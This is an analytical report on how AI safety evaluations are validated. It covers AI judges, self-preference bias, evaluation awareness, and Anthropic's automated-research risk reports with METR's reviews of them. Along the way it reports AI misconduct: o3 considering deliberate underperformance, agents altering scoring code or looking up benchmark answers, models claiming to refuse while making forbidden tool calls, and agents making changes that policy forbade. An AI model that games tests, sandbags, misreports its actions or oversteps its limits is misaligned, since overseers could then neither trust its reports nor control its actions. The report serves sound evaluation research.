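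Deeper access also introduces new methods that need validation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker when a prompt looks like a test, which researchers can use to check their tools. Telling this model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker and worked better than steering. Telling it that it was in deployment did much less, perhaps because a model can be tested while in deployment. Evaluators may therefore want to try adding a sentence to the prompt before requesting access to a model's internals, though a model not trained to produce the marker may react differently.

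### How well the wider evidence generalises

Evaluation awareness is one of several reasons to doubt that the results of tests for dangerous tendencies carry over to real use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examined 19 studies relevant to loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The studies covered eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances).

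Three of the researchers independently scored each study for construct validity, external validity and content validity (how fully a test covers the property being tested). For external validity, they considered, among other things, whether evaluation awareness might have affected the results. Some studies addressed several properties, so there were 25 sets of scores.

| Type of validity | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
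|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that some evidence points towards it but has serious weaknesses. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

The scores are more like careful opinions than measurements. All three raters agreed on 60% of them, and a standard measure of agreement beyond chance was only 0.24. Because most ratings were "caution", chance agreement was hard to estimate, and a measure better suited to such lopsided scores gave 0.67.

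One of the "insufficient" scores went to a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the forerunner of *EvalDetectBench*. The study found that leading models could often tell tests from real use. All three raters marked down its construct validity because a model might simply remember a public benchmark from its training data. This objection is fair if the question is whether a model understands its own situation, but it matters much less to someone relying on a safety test, because a model that remembers the test can change its behavior just as easily as one that works out it is being tested.

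Uuk and colleagues also rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", though more generous scoring would have reversed the rating. They stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and covered models up to the middle of that year. Li and colleagues' results for newer models suggest that the rating is out of date for the ability to spot tests.

Better studies could improve many of these scores, but Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be out of reach for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether a model would copy itself out of its developer's control would have to give the model a real chance to do so.

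## AI systems that grade AI systems

A safety test of an agent can produce thousands of transcripts (records of what the agent said and did), and an evaluator has to decide which ones contain a failure. Evaluators increasingly use an AI judge for this, a model that scores the output or behaviour of another model, or sometimes its own. The judge is then part of the test method, so it needs to be validated too.

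### How an AI judge works

Suppose the bank wants to know how often its agent makes an unauthorised payment. The evaluator first prepares the transcripts, including each tool call and its result, and then the scoring instructions, which define a failure and may include the bank's own rules. The judge receives both and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, with a short reason. Finally, people who haven't seen the verdicts label a sample of the same transcripts, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's.

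Each step of AI grading involves choices that readers of the final score rarely see. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used a judge that saw at most 600 characters of any tool result, and only the beginning and end of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. The judge scored every transcript twice, and a split verdict counted as a pass.

Evaluators depend on AI judges mainly because there is too much material for people to read. According to Business Today, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. An automatic monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000, and about 50 urgent cases a week reached a person.

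In real use, the bank also has no stored correct answer for a customer's new request, whereas a benchmark can compare an agent's final result with a stored answer.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Evaluators often report how frequently a judge agrees with people. That figure can mislead badly when failures are rare. Suppose people and a judge both label 1,000 transcripts:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
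|---|---|---|---|
| People find it dangerous | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| People find it safe | 30 | 930 | 960 |

They agree on 950 transcripts, or 95%, yet the judge missed half of the dangerous ones. A judge that passed every transcript would have a higher agreement rate, 96%.

Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of flagging:

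κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the judge flags 5% of transcripts and people flag 4%. By chance they would both flag 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% and both pass 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2%, so they would agree on 91.4%. They actually agree on 95%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of a judge that passes everything.

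One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. When Im and a second annotator tightened their criterion for whether an agent had followed company policy, their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31. Both had become more likely to answer "compliant", so the agreement expected by chance had also risen. The share of dangerous cases the judge catches and the share of safe cases it flags are more useful measures.

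To measure how often an AI judge misses transcripts it should flag, people have to read transcripts that it passed. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 transcripts and flags 50, of which 30 are false alarms, and misses 20 that it should have flagged. An evaluator who checks only the 50 flagged transcripts will find the 30 false alarms but none of the 20 misses. A random sample of 100 of the 950 passed transcripts would contain about two of the misses.

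### Do judges favour their own work?

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from another model. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need a separate measure of quality. In mathematics and coding, they can check which answer is right. For open-ended work, they rely on people or a panel of other models.

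Even with a correct answer key, it is hard to measure how much a judge favours its own answers. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and will then sometimes pick its own by luck. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this by having each judge choose between its own wrong answer and a right one, and then between a different model's wrong answer and the same right one. Self-preference is measured as the difference in how often the judge picks the wrong answer in the two cases.

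Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, which leaves 19 percentage points of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies, three of them from 2025, with this control. Across 37,448 comparisons, it removed about 90% of the measured effect, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Most of the judges were older, openly downloadable models, and the larger ones tended to keep more of the bias.

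This means that many judges don't show favouritism, but they are still unreliable. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy as a judge was close to chance on questions it had failed itself, whichever other model had supplied the wrong answer. Using a judge from another company may remove favouritism, but it won't improve accuracy if the new judge can't answer the questions either.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, compared how models score their own and each other's work when writing style is removed. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then scored their own and each other's sets from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 scored its own sets 0.86 points higher than the others, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers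 adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings.

The researchers then told the judges who had made each set, sometimes falsely. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed this effect.

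Self-preference has proved harder to remove on medical questions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Removing the detailed scoring instructions did not weaken this bias. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether hiding authorship helps. Their different tasks may explain this, since a list of ready-made story ingredients contains no medical claims. A judge model that is wrong about a drug will tend to approve an answer containing the same mistake, even if the author is hidden. Evaluators should still hide authorship because it takes almost no effort, but they shouldn't rely on it.

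*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites two studies that found AI judges favouring models from their own family, one of them after adjusting for answer quality. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own* describes a study of more than 130 models by Goel and colleagues, in which judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled theirs, even after the researchers accounted for differences in performance. The study also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. Using a competitor's model as the judge may therefore give less protection against bias than it seems to.

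### Four ways to score a customer-service agent

Im's study, from November 2026, tested judges on work much closer to the bank's. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, handled 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers, using tools that could change bookings and orders. Im scored every conversation in four ways:

- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compared the final database and the agent's actions with a stored correct answer.
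- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript.
- The same judge read the transcript together with the company's policy.
- A simple action check, which used no AI, compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent had made one.

The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. The judge was more lenient in nearly all the disagreements. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed, and failed 17 that native scoring passed.

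To find out which scorer was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing the scores. In 11 of these, the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a booking when the airline's rules did not allow it. These conversations often ended politely, and the judge passed all 11. Im then repeated the judging with complete transcripts and stronger models.

| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly |
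|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
| Action check | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 | 82% |

A judge that passed every conversation without reading it would have reached 57% agreement, so the smaller judge added very little. The stronger judge was clearly better without the policy, but when given the policy, it failed most of the good conversations as well as the bad ones.

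The action check's perfect result on the 11 forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks, because a conversation entered that group only if the agent had changed something in a task that called for no change, which is what the check detects. A broader and fairer comparison uses the 53 conversations in which people found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The action check caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and native scoring caught 40. Most of the action check's misses were changes that the task called for but that the agent made incorrectly or at the wrong time.

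This suggests that the bank should use both. It could list the kinds of request that should lead to a payment and compare the list with its payment records, at almost no cost. The comparison would catch a payment that nobody should have made, but not one that went to the wrong account.

### Reading the logs as well as the score

Native scoring came closest to the human labels, but it can also be wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should systematically study the record of what an agent received, did and produced, because a pass or fail result alone hides too much. They did this for an airline benchmark similar to Im's and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks made the benchmark understate by nearly 50% how consistently agents could complete a task five times in a row.

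Scores can also be too high. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found the answers to security challenges in blogs, returned solutions written to satisfy the test, or altered the scoring code to report success. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. Blocking the website that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered the models' scores by about 15%. NIST counts this as cheating even if no instruction forbade it, because the test no longer measures what its designer intended.

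The failures that matter for safety may not show in the final result, because an agent can break a rule along the way and still reach the correct answer. Im cites a study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8 to 17% of the agents' changes to data violated policy even though the database ended up correct.

Reading logs at this scale usually also requires an AI judge, so it has the same problem. How much this matters depends on the claim. If an evaluator is looking for cases of an agent deleting a database, people can quickly confirm each one, so false alarms do little harm. But an evaluator who wants to claim that no agent deleted a database has to know how many cases the judge misses.

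### Moving a judge to a new domain

An AI judge has a validated domain like any other method, and Im's experiment includes an accidental example of what can happen outside it. Some agents needed approval from an AI checker before changing any data. To save space, the checker saw only the first 800 characters of each message. This limit truncated 27.5% of the airline tool results and 59.4% of the retail ones.

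The checker was the same in the airline and retail settings, but the retail messages were longer. In one retail conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the status, and the system then ended the conversation. Im did not measure how often this happened, and the checkers had no statistically significant effect in either setting.

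The length of a transcript can also matter when the judge sees all of it. In a study by Mohammadi that Im cites, judges found only 45% of the faults within an agent's work when its final answer was correct. Giving Im's own judges the complete transcripts barely changed their accuracy, so truncation was not the main problem there.

A new language is probably the easiest change to check, because people who read it are usually easy to find and can plant known failures in the transcripts. Specialist content is harder to check because few people can supply the correct labels. The medical study used outside judges for comparison, which shows whether a judge gives itself unusually high scores. But if all the judges share a mistake about a treatment, only a doctor or a clinical trial will expose it.

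Judging is hardest when the model being assessed is more capable than its judge. The judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested did worst on questions they could not answer themselves, and a more capable model will produce a lot of work that its judge could not. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of the 11 forbidden changes even though it was judging agents built on much older models. Safety assessors, by contrast, often have a new model that is stronger than any judge except itself, so they can choose either a weaker judge or one that may favour its own work.

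Assessors can ease the problem by asking the judge narrower questions. A judge too weak to tell whether complicated code contains a hidden flaw may still be able to tell whether the agent opened a file without permission.

### The case for using judges

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Im and the second annotator initially agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84% of conversations, and they had to settle 62 of the 120 conversations by discussion. Reviewers also get tired and can't read a billion decisions.

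Judges are cheap by comparison. The one that read the company's policy cost $5.10 to run twice on each of the 2,160 conversations, or about a quarter of a cent per conversation. Judges are also consistent, so an evaluator who knows how many failures a judge catches and how many clean sessions it wrongly flags can correct for its errors, as with the Indonesian scorer. This would be much harder with a reviewer whose standards drifted.

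The correction works only while those two figures stay accurate, so an evaluator needs a new sample of human labels whenever the language, the tools, the model under test or the judge changes. Labeling a few hundred items takes far less work than reading everything. Without those labels, the 98.2% consistency in Im's study shows only that the judge would usually repeat its verdicts, including the wrong ones.

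### What models report about themselves

The easiest way to assess a model is to ask it whether it succeeded, what it can do or whether it broke a rule. Researchers can check its answers against the facts, as they can with any other judgement.

Results from Roytburg and colleagues give reason to doubt models' reports of their own success. Across mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions that models had answered wrongly, the average probability they gave to their own answer over a correct one ranged from 15% to 68%. The models in those experiments were shown a correct answer alongside their own, but a model reporting on its finished work doesn't have one. Its reports of success are likely to be least reliable on tasks it has failed.

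Reports about ability can also understate it. Kirgis and colleagues describe an OpenAI model, o3, that proposed in its written reasoning to answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score might bring a penalty. In another test, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so someone who saw only its final answers would have noticed nothing unusual.

The best way to check a model's behaviour is to use a record that the model did not write. The models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call, so an evaluator who relied on the model's own account would have recorded a refusal. An admission is more useful than a denial because an evaluator can look up the admitted action.

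### Anthropic's 26% estimate

In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude was leading. The ratings run from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where AI does it fully autonomously. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Anthropic put 26% of the measured work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February. It found no area where Claude had reached AL5.

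Anthropic published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. The judge and the worker come from the same model family. But the models were rating who led the work, not how good it was, so the studies of self-preference don't show which way any bias would run. Decisions missing from the records may matter more than such bias. If a researcher decides what to try over lunch, that decision won't appear in the computer records the judge works from, and the judge may credit Claude with leading a task that a person had already shaped.

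The February total was below 1%, so the judge could not have been wrongly giving Claude the lead on, say, 10% of all tasks that month. If the same model and instructions rated both months, and the tasks were broadly similar, such errors can explain very little of the rise. But the tasks may well have changed, because people who trust an agent more tend to leave less evidence of their own part in the work. A newer judge might also distinguish collaborating from leading differently.

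Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there are no standard methods for such measurements. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to bring in several outside organisations and give them access to internal systems and data.

These evaluators could test the estimate fairly quickly. Establishing who led each of 300 randomly chosen tasks would give them the true share to within about five percentage points. They would need to interview the people involved as well as read the records, but staff members' estimates of how much AI contributes also have weaknesses.

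## A staff survey used to rule out automated research

Seven months before Anthropic published its 26% estimate, it relied on employees' opinions to answer a related question, whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job. Their answers were the main evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated that risk "very low", the most reassuring of its four ratings. It rated sabotage and known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

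Anthropic defines automated research as AI doing most or all of the work that advances a field such as energy, robotics, cyberwarfare or AI itself. It could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, and an AI system with dangerous goals could use new technology against people. Anthropic thought the stakes could be several times higher than for any other threat in the report.

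### Why the decision came down to a survey

Anthropic set its threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher, which is well below automating a whole field. Most of its tests for this were short, self-contained tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored too high on them to rule out that ability. In one, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours, and the model's best result, with experimental tooling, was 427-fold. In another, it sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, against a threshold of fourfold. On a set of AI research tasks, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 at which Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out entry-level ability.

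As with the written biology tests, the scores had become too high to rule out the ability to do research, but they didn't establish it either, because a researcher also has to choose problems and keep a project going for weeks.

Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card in early February that its decision rested mainly on the staff survey, that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model", and that the distance to the threshold was unclear. In the risk report later that month, it described the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. The two statements are compatible, since automating an entire field is much harder than replacing a junior researcher, but the survey covered only the latter.

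### Sixteen answers

Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles. The decisive question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

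Eleven people chose that answer. Three thought a replacement was likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as that the model was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the risk report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

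That was not quite accurate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". So fifteen people had put the chance below 50%.

Even sixteen clear answers could not have supported "very low", because "unlikely" covered both someone who thought the chance was 0.1% and someone who thought it was 49%. The table shows the lowest and highest average probability that each set of answers allows, if the five people who did not choose "unlikely" meant anything from 50% to 100%. The last row uses an option METR recommended for future surveys, "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)".

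| Answers | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, 16 people | 16% | 66% |
| After the follow-up, 15 people | 0% | 50% |
| The same 15 people, if all had chosen "<1%" | 0% | 1% |

The chance of a catastrophe must be well below these figures, because replacing a junior researcher is not itself a catastrophe. How far below depends on numbers that Anthropic did not give. Suppose that a model able to replace junior researchers had a 10% chance of also being able to automate a whole field, and that this ability carried a 10% chance of catastrophe. An employee who put the chance of replacement at 40% would then be implying a 1 in 250 risk of catastrophe, while one who put it at 1% would be implying a risk of 1 in 10,000. Most people would call only the second risk very low, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

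The small sample matters less than it might seem. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, up to about 17% of the workforce could still say yes, by the usual 95% standard. Surveying 500 people would give a more precise estimate of how many employees tick "below 50%", but it would not show whether they are right.

The wording may also have pushed answers downwards. Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter set of safeguards that might apply if the model crossed the threshold. At the start of the survey, Anthropic told staff that their answers would be one of the main inputs to the decision on whether those safeguards applied. The table containing the crucial question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

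The follow-up had a similar weakness, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers pointed to a higher risk. It had good reason to query answers that seemed inconsistent, but if any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would not have caught it. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

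### METR's objections

METR graded each objection by severity. A "significant" issue created real doubt about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion, while a "critical" one would probably have changed that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. It wrote two versions of the review, and two objections appear only in the original.

| Objection | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research will pose this risk before other fields do | Significant |
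| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic presented a missing answer as a "no" (original version only) | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have influenced answers | Minor |
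| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| Anthropic left out that the improvements were meant to be "modest" (original version only) | Minor |

The first objection is that Anthropic assessed only AI research but drew a conclusion about all other sciences. It called AI research the field it understood best and its "early proxy" for the rest. The inference holds if AI research is the first field that models can automate, because a model that can't automate it then can't automate any other. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in several fields, run trials of how much AI helps in each, or asked specialists who had tried to automate their own work.

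The assumption seems safer for biology than for cyberattacks. Biologists need laboratories, and the novice trial suggests that good advice from a model does not quickly lead to finished experiments. Cyberattacks, like AI research, take place on computers, and an attacker often knows at once whether an attempt has worked, so it isn't obvious that AI research would come first.

METR did not examine the question in depth because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also said it had not reviewed the report's separate sections on chemical and biological weapons. Accredited laboratories have to state this kind of limit in their scope. Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low in "any domain", which includes the fields it had just said were outside its expertise.

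The objection about acceleration applies to the threshold itself. METR gave the example of AI doing all the engineering, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. If that work had previously taken 80% of a project's time, and the AI did it almost instantly, the project would finish in about a fifth of the time. People would still be in charge, so a test for full automation would not detect the speedup.

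### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

METR changed its mind partly because of evidence Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this helpful but still insufficient. It also relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, in the months since release, that Opus 4.6 was automating much of any dangerous science.

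This position is consistent, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. If someone argues that a bridge is safe because 16 commuters thought it would probably hold, an engineer can reject that argument and still find the bridge safe after inspecting it. That finding would not make polling commuters a more reliable way to assess the next bridge.

METR's other evidence has limits too. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, estimates the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), even the expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated by early 2026, so METR's tests were developing the same problem as Anthropic's. The absence of public reports is fairly good evidence that a widely available model had not openly transformed a science, but weaker evidence about secret programmes.

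### How well people judge what AI does for them

METR's doubts about staff surveys come partly from its own research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a study of 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

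The measure was the percentage change in completion time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts did no better. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

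The programmers themselves recorded how long they spent on each task, and the totals contradicted their general impression. That is an argument for asking Anthropic's staff to log particular tasks instead of giving an overall opinion.

The programmers thought that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, so the programmers were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic's 16 employees also estimated how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, and the median was 100%, or a doubling. Dividing that doubling by the same factor would leave a gain of about 34%. This is not a reliable correction, because the people, tasks and models were all different, but it shows how much an error of that size could matter. The employees' estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests that they either had very different jobs or interpreted the question very differently.

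The trial gives grounds for distrusting the staff's estimates, but it doesn't show which way they err. The programmers overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, they would have been too ready to say that the model could replace a researcher, and their "unlikely" would be more reassuring than it looks. But the trial measured how well people judge time saved on tasks they have just done, whereas Anthropic asked for a forecast of what the model could do after three months of improvements, and some respondents may not have used it much. METR was especially sceptical of that kind of judgement.

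### Later data on developers

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. Becker and colleagues warned that it applied to early-2025 tools in one setting. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the original | −18% | −38% to +9% |
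| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because AI had become so popular that developers avoided working without it. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

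All this probably makes the measured benefit too small, and METR believes the true speed-up was larger, though it is hard to say by how much. In its progress report, METR wrote that the new data suggest "material acceleration", but in the full account it called them only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. A reader who saw only the progress report would be more confident than the data justify.

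Developers also began running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task became hard to define. Surveys may be one of the few practical methods left, and METR still thinks carefully worded ones can be useful. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, as distinct from how much faster they were working. The two can differ a great deal. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. The speed-up is large, but the gain in value may be small if she would never have spent a week on it.

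Anthropic's later surveys have run into this problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what Anthropic meant by "productivity uplift" in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On one reading, a fourfold gain means the company would do equally well without AI if its staff could do four hours of work in every hour. An employee thinking only of typing code could give the same figure and mean a much smaller overall gain.

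### The terms of the review

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, after the risk report was public, and gave Anthropic a list of disagreements later that month. It worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the text before publication. Anthropic could ask METR to remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if that had happened. The published text had no redactions.

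As with the review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. One safeguard was that Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if the review had not appeared. A reviewer who knows that the company can block publication might still soften a judgement, and readers can't check for that. In this case METR can't have softened its judgement much, since it called the evidence inadequate in its summary.

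METR wrote a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct two points after reading the first. Anthropic would make clear that one person had not directly answered, and would add the word "modest". METR dropped those two objections from the updated version and published both versions in May. It again recommended the original, which was sensible because the updated version gives Anthropic credit for corrections it had not yet published.

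Anthropic had first tried this arrangement the year before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR began seeing drafts in August 2025 and finished its review in late October, so Anthropic could fix problems before the final version. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published review listed nine minor and three significant ones, a few of them new. METR agreed with the report's conclusion and, unlike in 2026, also thought the report's evidence was good enough to support it.

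In the pilot, Anthropic's staff also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR needed to rely on. One concerned the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

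METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. A few interviews would also have been useful in 2026, since METR had only Anthropic's summaries of what the five respondents said when the company followed up.

The pilot also had a nondisclosure agreement and a check before publication. METR described an informal understanding that the check was for confidential information, not for approving METR's conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. An explicit veto looks worse than that arrangement, though it may only have stated a power the company already had.

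### What outside review achieved

The strongest argument for giving METR access is that it found things nobody else could have found. A careful reader of the public documents could work out that five people had first answered differently and that the question was about a 50% chance, but not that one of the five never directly answered or what Anthropic had titled the survey. In the pilot, a request for details corrected a mistaken belief inside the company about how it had trained its own model. Anthropic deserves some credit for both, because it handed over the material and let METR publish criticism of it.

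But METR's review did not make the original decision any safer, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 about three months earlier and METR could not make the company repeat the survey with better questions. Anthropic can also truthfully say that an outside reviewer agreed that the risk was very low, without mentioning that the reviewer found its evidence inadequate and had not examined biology or cybersecurity.

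METR also limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the risk report nor the review applied to it.

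## Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its May review of the February risk report, METR had complained that Anthropic's staff survey could not detect whether AI was greatly accelerating research without fully automating it. Anthropic addressed speed directly in its second risk report, which it published on 14 August 2026 and which covered events up to mid-July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes the wording as "by less than a factor of 2".

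The factor of two comes from Anthropic's own safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where automated AI research has doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI began to speed it up. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists what the company plans to have in place by then, including ambitious security projects against the world's best-resourced attackers and full logs of critical AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble. Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. Its greatest fear is that AI research would then accelerate itself, with an effective increase in scale of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year.

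### The evidence in August

Anthropic relied partly on an index that combines many benchmark results. The Opus models matched the trend Anthropic had extrapolated from earlier models, while Mythos was several months ahead of it. Anthropic did not think help from AI had caused that jump.

Anthropic also had a newer test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thought a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. To keep the test hard, Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. This should have put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, yet it outscored the later Mythos 5, so a gap of a few points may not mean much.

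METR also complained in its May review that Anthropic had assessed only AI research and drawn a conclusion about every science. This time Anthropic also looked at robotics, biotechnology, energy and several other fields, but the evidence was thin. Anthropic's estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

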